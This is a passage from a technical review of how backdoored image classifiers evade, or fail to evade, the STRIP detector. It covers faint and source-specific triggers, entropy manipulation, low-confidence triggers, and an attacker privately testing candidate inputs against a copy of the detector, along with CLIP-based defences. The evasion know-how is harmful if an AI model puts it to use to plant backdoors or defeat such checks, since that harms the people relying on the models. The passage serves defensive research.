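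The similarity score alone detected 90% to 100% of triggered inputs in three attacks with patch triggers, but none in a fourth attack, whose faint trigger covers the whole image. The variation score alone detected 96% in the fourth attack but only 44% in one of the others. Together they detected at least 90% in all four. These scores compare heads within one prediction, whereas STRIP uses predictions on several copies of an input, so the result supports combining summaries for STRIP only by analogy.

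When the two scores were combined, the false alarm rate was almost equal to the sum of their separate rates. On one model the scores flagged 0.54% and 1.06% of clean inputs separately and 1.58% together, and on another they flagged 4.22% and 1.76% separately and 5.94% together. A defender who wants to add a second score to STRIP and keep the FRR within 1% would therefore have to divide that 1% between the two scores. This would mean lowering the threshold on the average entropy, which raises the survival rate needed for detection.

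## Triggers that take effect in only some of the perturbed copies

An attack succeeds if its trigger works on the input that the model receives, but STRIP detects the trigger only if it also works in most of the dozens of copies that blend that input with another image. By the estimates above, at an FRR of 1%, it has to work in roughly 70% of the copies for photographs and 85% for traffic signs.

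The FAR doesn't show how often an attack gets past STRIP and still works because, as noted earlier, it also counts inputs on which the trigger failed. What matters is $W$, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output and also pass. Let $A$ be the attack success rate and $F$ the FAR, both measured on the same triggered inputs. Then

$$\max(0,\; F-(1-A)) \;\le\; W \;\le\; \min(F,\, A)$$

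The upper limit holds because $W$ counts only inputs that pass and on which the trigger works. The lower limit holds because the trigger fails on a share $1-A$ of the inputs, so if a larger share passes, the trigger must work on some of the passing inputs. These limits can often separate a real evasion from a harmless one when a study does not report $W$.

### Faint triggers

One way to weaken a trigger is to make it fainter. In 2019, Gao and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 models with the same small trigger at different levels of transparency, and set the threshold to give an FRR of 0.5%. The scores below are in bits.

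| Transparency | Attack success rate | Lowest clean score | Highest triggered score | Threshold | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.0647 | 0.6218 | 0.2247 | 0.10% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0040 | 0.0172 | 0.1526 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.0323 | 0.0167 | 0.1546 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0314 | 3.04 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1459 | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.0235 | 4.31 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1001 | 0% |

At 90% transparency a person can hardly see the trigger, yet STRIP missed only one triggered image in a thousand. The inequality puts $W$ between 0.03% and 0.10%. The highest-scoring triggered image scored 0.62, nearly three times the threshold. If clean images on this model averaged about 0.97 bits, as they did on the model with an opaque version of the trigger, the trigger probably failed in about two-thirds of that image's copies.

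Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker who lowers the chance of detection also lowers the attack's success rate. Their results fit this conclusion, but a drop in success from 100% to 99.93% at a single setting is weak evidence for a general rule.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) suggests a likely reason why the faint trigger survived. They put a trigger on random images that belonged to none of the model's classes. Their traffic-sign models gave at least 98.7% of these images the attacker's label, even when all the attacker's training images had come from one class. As with the word trigger that worked among random words, the models had apparently learned to ignore the trigger's surroundings, and blending two images only gives the trigger another unfamiliar background.

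Some triggers are so easily disrupted that blending should erase them. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor built into the structure of a network instead of trained into it. The trigger changes each pixel value by at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, so that nearly all the values in the image fit a numerical pattern. An extra component overrides the normal prediction if enough values fit, with 90% required in the paper's example. Blending mixes each value with an unrelated one, after which only about half should fit by chance. The perturbed copies should therefore behave like those of a clean input, and the input should get a normal score.

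This is an inference from the design, not a test result. If it is right, saving the picture in a compressed format or photographing a print of it would probably destroy the pattern too, so the attacker would have to deliver the exact file.

### Source-specific triggers

Tang and colleagues describe a source-specific trigger in a face recognition system. The system identifies a corrupt system administrator as the CEO when the trigger is present, but correctly recognises everyone else, even if they carry the trigger. The model has to detect both the trigger and the features of the source class, and blending can damage either.

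Gao and colleagues tested a trigger designed to work only on certain source classes in CIFAR-10, although this attack lay outside their threat model. They used seven source classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs) and made "horse" the attacker's label. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two score distributions looked different on a graph, but the paper gives no error rates for this test.

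They conclude that STRIP is "not effective to detect source-label-specific triggers". They think a defender with some triggered examples might be able to exploit the difference between the distributions, but their threat model excludes such examples. Their conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic about their own test, because a threshold set from clean inputs would presumably still catch the triggered images with the lowest scores.

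Having seven source classes out of ten also makes detection easier. If overlays come evenly from all classes, about 70 out of 100 show an object on which the trigger works. That number falls to 10 with one source class out of ten, and to between two and three with one out of 43. Tang and colleagues argue that STRIP gets weaker as the number of classes grows because it draws a fixed number of overlays from all of them.

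They tested the argument with their "targeted contamination attack" (TaCT). When the attacker's training images all came from one class of traffic sign (the source class), the trigger still worked on 55% to 67% of triggered images across all classes. To confine the trigger to the source class, the attacker also adds cover images, which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. Cover images amounting to 0.1% of the training set reduced the trigger's success rate outside the source class to 12.1%, and 1% reduced it to 4.7%. The success rate within the source class stayed between 96% and 98%.

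So the drawback is small for an attacker who can supply training images for several classes. Gao and colleagues point out that some attackers can't do this, as in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and an attacker has no control over the classes that belong to others.

Tang and colleagues report the share of clean images a defender would have to flag to catch a given share of the triggered ones. In the columns marked "source overlays", they gave STRIP an advantage by drawing every overlay from the source class.

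| Triggered images caught | GTSRB, ordinary trigger | GTSRB, TaCT | GTSRB, TaCT, source overlays | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, TaCT | CIFAR-10, TaCT, source overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.82% | 75.4% | 54.2% | 0% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| 99% | 4.66% | 95.7% | 66.6% | 0% | 71.8% | 39.4% |
| 99.5% | 6.60% | 96.9% | 71.6% | 0% | 95.7% | 74.6% |

A detector that flags three-quarters of clean traffic signs is useless. The table gives the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, whereas Gao and colleagues report the miss rate (FAR) at a fixed false alarm rate (FRR), so the table does not show the FAR at an FRR of 1%. For TaCT, though, that FAR must be above 5% on both datasets, because detecting 95% of the triggered images already means flagging far more than 1% of the clean ones.

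The results only partly support the argument about the number of classes. As the argument predicts, STRIP did much worse on the task with 43 classes than on the one with 10, and drawing overlays from the source class helped on both. But false alarms remained far above the level for ordinary triggers, when they should have fallen back to it if a shortage of suitable overlays were the whole problem. A large gap between the two datasets also remained, 54.2% against 11.3%, even though the number of classes no longer affected which overlays STRIP used.

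Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the mixing, which destroys some features of the source class. The gap between datasets could also be due to differences in the networks and the number of cover images. Another possible cause is that clean traffic signs scored lower than clean photographs in STRIP's original tests, which leaves less room for a threshold below the clean scores.

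A real defender wouldn't know the source class, so they couldn't use the source-class version directly. They could repeat the check with overlays from each class, but on GTSRB that means 43 checks per input, or 430 model runs with ten copies per check. They would also have to divide the permitted false alarms among the 43 checks.

TaCT does leave traces in the network's internal representations of images. Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, uses these representations, which STRIP doesn't need. It caught 95% of triggered inputs while flagging 0.32% of clean ones on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. They estimate that SCAn becomes reliable only after receiving about 50 triggered images.

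### Triggers that cover the image or change with it

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used changes to a person's face as triggers, whereas a sticker occupies one place and looks the same on every image. Some triggers are filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, that make a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling. Others are natural expressions, such as a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth. They had automated passport control partly in mind, since officers can ask a traveller to take off glasses but can't remove a facial expression.

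Sarkar and colleagues expected these triggers to be hard to detect because they are large, spread over the whole image and different on each face, while many detectors search for a small, fixed pattern. This reasoning doesn't transfer directly to STRIP, which makes no assumption about a trigger's size. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty at 70% transparency covering the entire CIFAR-10 image. The attack succeeded 99.98% of the time, and every triggered image still scored lower than every clean one. The margin was narrow, though. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest clean score was 0.0035.

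A facial expression may well be a more fragile trigger than the Hello Kitty image, which is the same picture every time. An expression depends on the positions of facial features relative to one another, and a blend of two faces has two mouths. The filter version of FaceHack is also source-specific, because it makes the model classify photographs of one chosen person as another. A low detection rate for that version would not show whether the cause was the spread of the trigger or its restriction to one person.

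The evidence about triggers that change with the image is firmer. In the comparison with SCALE-UP described earlier, STRIP did no better than guessing on the warping trigger or on the trigger that gives each image its own pattern.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, found something similar with a newer attack that exploits machine unlearning, in which a provider removes the influence of particular training records on request. The attacker contributes two sets of altered images with correct labels, one that teaches the backdoor and one that suppresses it. The backdoor stays mostly dormant until the attacker requests deletion of part of the suppressing set. The trigger is a faint perturbation that a separate network generates for each image.

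Zhao and colleagues ran STRIP before and after the deletion, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They published the results as graphs of the entropy distributions, without error rates.

| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered scores compared with clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before deletion | 12.67% | 93.35% | Substantial overlap |
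| CIFAR-10, after deletion | 87.87% | 83.24% | Substantial overlap |
| ImageNet-10, before deletion | 14.35% | 83.21% | Substantial overlap |
| ImageNet-10, after deletion | 82.13% | 76.50% | Shifted higher |

The overlap before deletion means little, because the trigger fails on about six images in seven and those images should score like clean ones. The overlap after deletion is much more informative, because the trigger then fails on only about 12% of CIFAR-10 images, too few to account for most of the distribution. If STRIP passed even half of the triggered images, $W$ would be at least 38% by the inequality.

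On ImageNet-10 the triggered images scored higher on average than the clean ones, the opposite of what STRIP relies on. This suggests that a low threshold would catch a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. The cause could be a partly effective trigger splitting the model's output, but a graph of averages can't confirm that. A defender could also flag unusually high scores, but this would use up part of the false alarm allowance and would not help with the CIFAR-10 model.

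The attack also requires the attacker to contribute about 4% of the training set and then have 250 CIFAR-10 records deleted, and it lowers the model's accuracy on clean images by ten percentage points. Most of that loss comes from the deletion method, since removing the same number of ordinary records from a model without a backdoor lowered accuracy by more than seven points. With a different method, which retrains only the affected part of the model, accuracy fell by less than one point and attack success reached 89%. Zhao and colleagues did not use that method for the STRIP test.

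### Backdoors weakened on purpose

All the triggers discussed so far succeed on most of the unperturbed inputs they are meant for. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) treat the attack success rate (ASR) as something the attacker can choose, and consider an attacker who chooses a low one. They continued training an ordinary backdoored model until the trigger worked on only a small share of inputs. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

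They tested STRIP on models with either a patch trigger or a pattern blended over the image. Before they weakened the triggers, triggered inputs scored near zero, well apart from the clean ones. Afterwards, the two distributions overlapped substantially. As they increased the strength of the perturbation, the original triggers kept working while the weakened ones failed quickly. They show both results as graphs and conclude that STRIP fails, but give no FAR or FRR.

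The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as in the dormant models above. Suppose the weakened trigger works on a tenth of the triggered inputs, and these happen to have the lowest scores. STRIP could then catch all of them, while the other nine-tenths scored like clean inputs and made the two distributions look alike. In the inequality, when $A$ is 10%, an FAR of 90% allows $W$ to be zero. An FAR of 99% would mean that at least 9% of triggered inputs both worked and passed, but it's hard to tell 90% from 99% from two overlapping histograms.

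The supposition is plausible. An input on which a weak trigger still works is probably one on which the trigger has an unusually strong effect, and a strong effect is more likely to survive blending. When they discuss the graph, Riaz and Yu do not say whether it includes only inputs on which the trigger succeeds. Either a graph restricted to those inputs or a separate FAR for them would show whether the supposition is correct.

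They do show that some of the backdoor remains. Gradient-based optimisation, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels, took an average of about 30 steps to obtain the target label from a clean model, but only about two for triggered inputs on which the weakened backdoor had failed. In a separate test they reduced the colour depth of images and blurred them, which removed the effect of 80% of ordinary gradient-based attacks but only 0.05% of the weakened backdoor's successes. Those successes evidently withstand some kinds of image change, which is another reason to measure their scores under blending.

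### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a trigger too weak to survive blending is also too weak to be much use. Gao and colleagues' tests on the two-layer CIFAR-10 model and on speech provide some evidence for this, since many of the triggered inputs that went undetected had lost the trigger's effect.

The reply works for ordinary triggers that occasionally fail, but not for triggers designed to depend on more of the image. TaCT succeeded on at least 96% of images from its source class, and the unlearning attack succeeded on more than 80% of images after the deletion. These attacks are less flexible, because the attacker has to target certain classes or prepare a separate trigger for every image. They also require more control over the training data.

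Riaz and Yu reply that a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. A supplier who distributes a backdoored model can keep a copy, privately test many triggered inputs on it, and submit only one that works. The defender, however, needs a signal that is reliable across many inputs.

The same reasoning extends to STRIP itself, because a supplier can run the detector as well as the model. If each candidate independently has a chance $W$ of working and passing, the chance of finding at least one among $k$ candidates is

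$$1-(1-W)^k$$

If $W$ is 10%, 22 candidates give the attacker a 90% chance of success. Private testing can also help with a backdoor that nobody has weakened, as with the two-layer model, where the FAR was 0.6% at an FRR of 1%. If four in ten of the accepted images still worked, as in the ten that Gao and colleagues examined, $W$ was about 0.24%, and the attacker would need around 960 candidates for a 90% chance. In STRIP's traffic-sign test, classifying and checking an image with ten copies took about 11 milliseconds. At that speed, the search would take roughly ten seconds.

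This estimate rests on only ten images, and it doesn't apply to a strong trigger on a deeper network. On the eight-layer CIFAR-10 model with the small opaque trigger, all 2,000 triggered scores were practically zero. Those results give no reason to expect that an attacker testing privately would find an image above the threshold in a few thousand more attempts.

Instead of a backdoor, an attacker with a copy of the model can use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Gao and colleagues note that someone who wants to attack particular inputs might prefer these. By Riaz and Yu's figures, the weakened backdoor cuts the optimisation steps from about 30 to two, but even 30 steps take little compute. The backdoor's more valuable advantage is probably that the resulting inputs withstand blurring and reduced colour depth, if the defender applies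 such filters.

Private testing also requires the attacker to control exactly what the model receives. This is realistic for an image file uploaded to a website, although the attacker's copy is a less reliable guide if the customer retrains the model before using it. It is much less realistic for a sticker on a road sign or a smile at passport control, because the camera produces a new image each time and the attacker can't choose which one the model classifies. Such an attacker needs the kind of robust trigger that STRIP is best at catching.

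## Output confidence as something training can set

As the traffic-sign figures showed, a trigger that works in every perturbed copy can still escape STRIP if the model's confidence in the attacker's class is too low. Training affects a model's confidence as well as which class it ranks first, so whoever trains the model can influence the scores of both triggered and clean inputs. Attackers have done this on purpose, and ordinary training choices can have much the same effect.

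Even a small loss of confidence raises entropy quickly. The table shows this for a model with ten classes as it assigns less probability to its top class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine.

| Probability of the top class | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 1.83 |
| 0.40 | 2.87 |

On STRIP's CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, the threshold at an FRR of 1% was 0.28 bits, and clean inputs averaged 0.97 bits. If a trigger gave the target class a probability of 0.97 on every perturbed copy, the entropy would be just above that threshold. At a probability of 0.87, it would match the clean average. The attack would work as well as before, because the predicted label depends only on which class has the highest probability.

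### Entropy manipulation

Gao and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector this way in 2019, in an attack they called entropy manipulation. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with the large trigger so that blended copies of triggered images got random predictions. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended images, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor. Accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, compared with 87.34%. The clean and triggered scores had such similar distributions that a threshold could not separate them.

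Gao and colleagues reply that a defender can spot the manipulation without seeing a triggered input, because the clean scores are abnormal. Every clean score was above 3.0 bits, and the maximum is 3.32. Without the manipulation, clean scores on the model with this trigger had averaged 1.11 bits with a standard deviation of 0.31, so even 3.0 is about six standard deviations above the old average. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, which STRIP fits to clean scores when it sets the threshold. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormality when they repeated the attack on traffic signs.

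The attack was aimed at triggered images, but the clean scores moved too, probably because the model learned a broader rule than the attacker wanted. A blended image is easy to recognise as a blend whether or not it carries a trigger, so a model that learns to answer randomly on triggered blends may do so on all blends. An average entropy of 3.0 bits means that the winning class gets, on average, no more than about 35% of the probability.

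The high level of the clean scores is much better evidence of tampering than their shape. Even an untampered model's scores are only approximately normal, because entropy cannot be negative and a normal distribution has no lower limit. On MNIST, a target FRR of 0.05% put the fitted threshold below zero, where no input could score. Many untampered models would probably also fail a strict normality test on enough clean images.

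A level of 3.0 bits is easy to notice only because this attack raised the score further than it needed to. A defender who receives a single model doesn't know what a model without a backdoor would score on the same task, and the average clean scores in STRIP's main tests ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 bits.

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) removed this sign as well by matching the original distribution of scores on MNIST. This lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and attack success from 99.97% to 95.16%.

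So the defender's check catches crude manipulation but not careful manipulation. The lost accuracy might give the attacker away on MNIST, where the accuracy of a good model is well known, but a customer with a private task has no such figure to compare against. The loss could also be larger on other tasks. Clean digits already score close to zero, so triggered digits need to rise only slightly to match them, while photographs would require a larger change.

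### Triggers that win without confidence

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, designed a trigger that makes the attacker's class the top prediction without high confidence. They first examined what ordinary backdoor training does inside a network, by adding a layer of three neurons just before the final layer and plotting each image as a point in space after different amounts of training. As training continued, the triggered images moved further from the clean images and from the boundaries between classes. This explains why the model classifies triggered images with such high confidence and why perturbations so rarely change their label.

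In their low-confidence backdoor, the attacker's training images have labels that give the attacker's class only part of the probability, such as 0.4, and split the rest among the other classes. In the plot, the triggered images stayed mixed in with the clean ones. By the table above, such a prediction has an entropy of 2.87 bits, about ten times the CIFAR-10 threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered images when the chosen confidence was above 0.3. At 0.2, the model largely failed to learn it. Ali and colleagues report a success rate of 99% with STRIP in place. They give the false acceptance rates only as a graph, which shows that more triggered inputs pass STRIP as the chosen confidence falls. Raising the threshold caught more triggered inputs but also flagged more clean ones.

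The model might still predict the attacker's target class for every blended copy, but by a narrow margin. Or, since the triggered images now lie nearer the class boundaries, blending might push many of them across, so that the trigger fails in those copies. Counting the predicted labels would expose the trigger in the first case but not in the second.

In this attack, the attacker altered only 600 training images, about 1% of the set, and needed no knowledge of the network or the detector. But the attacker also has to supply labels as probabilities, and many training sets record only one class per image. An attacker who trains the model can use probability labels anyway.

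A triggered input may also be detectable before any blending. If the model is usually confident on clean images, a confidence of 0.4 is unusual, and a system that sends low-confidence predictions to a person would catch it. STRIP already runs the model on the unaltered input, so this check needs no extra model runs. The check becomes less effective as the attacker's chosen confidence approaches that of ordinary predictions.

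Low confidence also helped backdoors evade Universal Litmus Patterns, a method that tests a whole model by feeding it a fixed set of patterns and checking for suspicious outputs. In Ali and colleagues' tests, a version with ten patterns detected only one of eight low-confidence backdoors, and a version with one pattern detected none.

Ali and colleagues propose a remedy that works during training. After each round, they briefly train the model on trusted images and check whether its error on each of the other training images rises or falls. The error tends to rise on images with false labels, so they drop the images where it rises. This reduced attack success from over 90% to under 15%. The method requires trusted data equal to 2% to 15% of the training set, as well as control over training, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

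### Ordinary training choices

An honest developer also makes decisions that change a model's confidence, the simplest being the size of the network. Gao and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers to their usual one with eight, both with the large trigger.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | about 70% | 0.45% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
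| 8 layers | about 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that detection improves with network depth. They suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more firmly, which lowers the scores of triggered images, and that it also learns the features of each class more precisely, so blending disturbs clean images more and raises their scores. Their test of a deeper network on MNIST is consistent with this. But the deeper networks were also more accurate, so depth may matter only because it makes a better classifier. Two small networks per dataset can't show whether the trend continues in the far larger models now in use.

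Other training choices can make STRIP less effective. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested it on models trained for group robustness, meaning good accuracy on small groups within the data as well as on average. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of land birds and water birds. Most of the water birds appear against water, so models tend to misclassify the few that appear on land.

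A method called Just Train Twice deals with this by training a first model, collecting the images it gets wrong, and repeating those many times when training a second model. But the first model also gets the attacker's images wrong, because their labels are false. The method selected 98.5% of the attacker's images for repetition, compared with 94.6% of the smallest genuine group. The repetition raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 20.4%, even though the trainer had no bad intent.

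Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested STRIP by varying the threshold and counting how many inputs from each group it flagged. No threshold caught the triggered inputs without also catching clean ones. They believe this is partly because these methods need strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Here, the regularisation was a penalty on large weights, 10,000 times as strong as in their other experiments on Waterbirds. Small weights tend to produce unconfident outputs, so all inputs get high entropy.

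They did not test this explanation, and the overlap could instead come from inputs on which the trigger fails, as with the weakened backdoors described earlier. Here the trigger failed on about four in five inputs. A better test would use their models of celebrity faces, on which the same kind of attack succeeded more than 97% of the time. If the scores overlapped there too, failed triggers could not explain the overlap.

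Two other common techniques, label smoothing and mixup, change confidence more directly. Gao and colleagues did not vary either in their tests, but the training targets give some idea of their likely effects.

Label smoothing trains a model towards slightly less than full confidence. Instead of a probability of 1 for "cat", the target might be 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of nine other classes. A model that reproduced such targets exactly would have an entropy of 0.72 bits on every training image, including the attacker's. Triggered inputs would then no longer get the near-zero scores behind STRIP's best results. Detection could still work if clean scores stayed well above 0.72, since the defender sets the threshold using the same model's clean scores.

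Mixup may be a bigger problem, because it trains a model on images almost exactly like those STRIP creates. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. An equal blend of a cat and a truck gets the target "half cat, half truck", which has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose an honest developer uses mixup on a dataset that someone else has poisoned, and the attacker's label is "horse". An equal blend of a triggered cat and a truck gets the target "half horse, half truck", which also has an entropy of 1 bit. The model learns to give "horse" half the probability when the trigger is blended in at half strength. If it followed its targets exactly, clean and triggered inputs would both score about 0.9 bits, because about one overlay in ten would have the same label as the input and add no entropy. Real models don't follow their targets exactly, and a strong trigger might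 still dominate the blends, so we would need an experiment to find out how much of the gap between clean and triggered scores remains.

### Why rescaling may not restore the gap

If the trouble is that a model is too confident or not confident enough, a defender might try to correct its confidence before computing the entropy. The standard tool is temperature scaling. A classifier first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_M$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a number $T$ before the conversion:

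$$y_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label stays the same. The defender can apply a temperature without the logits by raising each published probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total, unless the service has rounded small probabilities to zero.

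The table shows the effect on two invented copies from a ten-class model. In the triggered copy, the attacker's class has a logit of 5 and the other nine have 0. In the clean copy, which blends two objects, two classes have a logit of 10 and the other eight have 0.

| Temperature | Entropy of the triggered copy (bits) | Entropy of the clean copy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
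| 2 | 2.33 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 2.30 |

At a temperature of 1, the triggered copy has lower entropy than the clean copy, which is the order STRIP relies on, but at 2 it has higher entropy. In the triggered copy, one class has a moderate lead over the other nine, so raising the temperature soon gives those nine a large combined share of the probability. In the clean copy, two classes are so far ahead of the rest that the output stays close to an even split between them.

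Lowering the temperature helps in this example, but it can't help if the logits of clean and triggered copies look alike. It also reduces the entropy of clean copies in which a single class leads by a small margin, which could make them look triggered.

Strong triggers are much less sensitive to temperature. The highest triggered score in STRIP's test with the small trigger, 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits, corresponds to a top logit roughly 24 above those of nine other classes with equal logits. The entropy would still be below 0.001 bits at a temperature of 2 and about 0.2 bits at 4. Temperature therefore matters most for triggers of moderate strength and for models with small logits.

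With only two classes, rescaling can change even less. The entropy then depends only on the gap between the two logits divided by $T$, so changing the temperature never alters which of two copies is more certain. It can reorder the average entropies of many copies, but only if the gaps of the clean and triggered copies already overlap.

This applies to the Waterbirds result because that task has two classes. If regularisation had only shrunk all the logits by the same factor, every entropy would have risen, but triggered copies with consistently larger logit gaps would still have had lower scores than clean ones, and a higher threshold would have separated them. High entropy for every input therefore does not fully explain the result. The gaps for triggered copies must also have stopped being consistently larger than those for clean ones, whether because regularisation weakened the trigger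 in particular or because the trigger failed on most of the images.

Developers usually choose the temperature to calibrate a model, so that about 80% of predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right. They do this on clean, unblended images, and the result does not show how the model treats blends or triggers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their own scores in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, and note that calibration alone does not make clean and poisoned examples separable.

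### A second model as a reference

All these checks rely on the confidence that the suspect model itself outputs. A clean model of the same design would show what normal scores should look like, but a customer who could train one could use that model instead. Gao and colleagues raise this objection against a rival detector that needs reference models. Even with a clean model for comparison, a difference in scores could come from a different training recipe rather than an attack.

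In their 2025 defence, Xu and colleagues instead use CLIP, a public model that learned to match images with text from 400 million examples. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without any training on the task. It is often less accurate than a specialised model, but the attacker had no part in making it.

The defence cleans a poisoned training set and does not check inputs at run time. It scores each training image twice. The first score is high if CLIP gives a low probability to the image's label, which suggests a false label. The second comes from a model trained on the suspicious data, and an unusually low value suggests that a trigger has made the image too easy to learn. The second score catches attacks in which the labels are correct.

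Xu and colleagues call both scores entropy, but each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one particular label. STRIP uses Shannon entropy instead. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The Shannon entropy is about 0.2 bits whatever the label is. Their score, in the same units, is 0.03 if the label is "dog" and 8.8 if it is "cat". Their score is therefore high when the model confidently disagrees with the label, while Shannon entropy stays low.

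Guided by CLIP's predictions, the defence then retrains the model on the images that look clean and makes it unlearn those that look poisoned. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Once the suspicious model existed, splitting the data and retraining took less than three minutes.

Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. One group of attacks weakened or partly hid the trigger in the training images to make the suspicious model less confident about them. These attacks succeeded at least 91% of the time without the defence and at most 2.4% with it. The split missed some of the attacker's images, but they contained so little of the trigger that the model learned almost nothing from them.

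Another attack, designed to confuse CLIP, mixed features of two classes in one image and labelled it as a third. Its success rate fell from 78–85% to at most 1.2%. CLIP was uncertain between the two classes in the image but still gave little probability to the third.

These results are encouraging, but the attackers could only supply data and had no control over training. The tests therefore don't cover a dishonest model supplier who manipulates entropy, and the defence would be of no use to a customer who receives a finished model without its training data. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the split, but it assumes that the scores separate clean from poisoned images reasonably well and that the scoring model did not train on the images it scores. They acknowledge that their implementation breaks the second condition.

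The reference model could also be poor or have a backdoor of its own. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy was 11.6% on a dataset with 100 classes, and the defence still kept attack success at or below 5%. But the defence failed completely against one attack on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%. The difference makes sense because 11.6% is nearly 12 times as accurate as guessing among 100 classes, whereas 13.4% is hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

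When they gave CLIP a backdoor, even one with the same trigger and target class, attack success stayed below 1%. They tested only the simple *BadNets* trigger, which the suspicious model's own score can detect without CLIP.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, present a newer method for run-time use in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*. It passes each input to both the suspicious model and an unmodified vision-language model such as CLIP, then compares the vision-language model's score for the suspicious model's label with its score for the best alternative. If the label scores too low by comparison, the system returns the vision-language model's answer instead. They report attack success below 1% on CIFAR-10.

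This score uses only the suspicious model's label and ignores its confidence, so entropy manipulation and low-confidence triggers don't directly help the attacker. It needs no clean samples or perturbed copies, but it does need a second model that is accurate on the task. In the 2025 tests, CLIP classified only 32.6% of German traffic signs correctly, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on them. The 2026 method tries to close such gaps by learning what each class looks like from the inputs it accepts as clean while in use. Its reliability on a specialised task therefore depends partly on inputs that an attacker may be able to send.

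## When a noise-resistant trigger is caught and when it passes

Most of the ways around STRIP described so far make the trigger less reliable, or the model less confident, when the detector alters the input. Some other detectors test for this weakness. Like STRIP, they perturb the input and rerun the model, but they flag inputs whose prediction changes too easily. STRIP therefore catches a trigger that survives nearly any amount of noise, but these detectors miss it.

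### Two opposite readings of the same measurement

Both types of detector measure how much a prediction changes when the input is perturbed. A stability alarm, such as STRIP or SCALE-UP, is designed on the assumption that a trigger is stronger than the natural features of an image, so it flags predictions that hardly change. An instability alarm is designed on the opposite assumption, that the attack is weaker than those features, and flags predictions that change under too little perturbation.

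| Trigger | Stability alarm | Instability alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile: fails in nearly every perturbed copy | Passes, because the copies behave like those of a clean input | Caught, if clean inputs keep their labels under the same perturbation |
| Partly resistant: works in some copies | Passes if it fails often enough to bring the score up to the clean range | Passes if it fails no more often than natural features do |
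| Fully resistant: works in nearly every copy | Caught, because clean inputs change more | Passes, because it looks like a clean input that is easy to recognise |

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, describe an extremely fragile backdoor. Their attack moves the boundary between two classes so close to one chosen image that rounding differences between two graphics processors change the image's label. The image carries no trigger. The effect survived noise of up to about a thousand of the smallest steps by which a floating-point number can change, and faded quickly beyond that. For a 32-bit pixel value near 1, a thousand steps come to roughly 0.0001, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are 0.004 apart. STRIP's blending would remove the effect and presumably give the image a normal score. A test with much weaker noise would show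 the label flipping, but it would show the same for clean images near a boundary. Möller and colleagues tested noise only as a way to disable the backdoor, not to detect it.

The two alarms need perturbations of different strengths. STRIP's blends have to be strong enough to make the model's predictions on clean images uncertain. An instability alarm needs changes gentle enough for clean images to keep their labels, or it would flag them too. The same trigger can therefore be more robust than natural features under one perturbation and less robust under another.

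### Noise tests for adversarial examples

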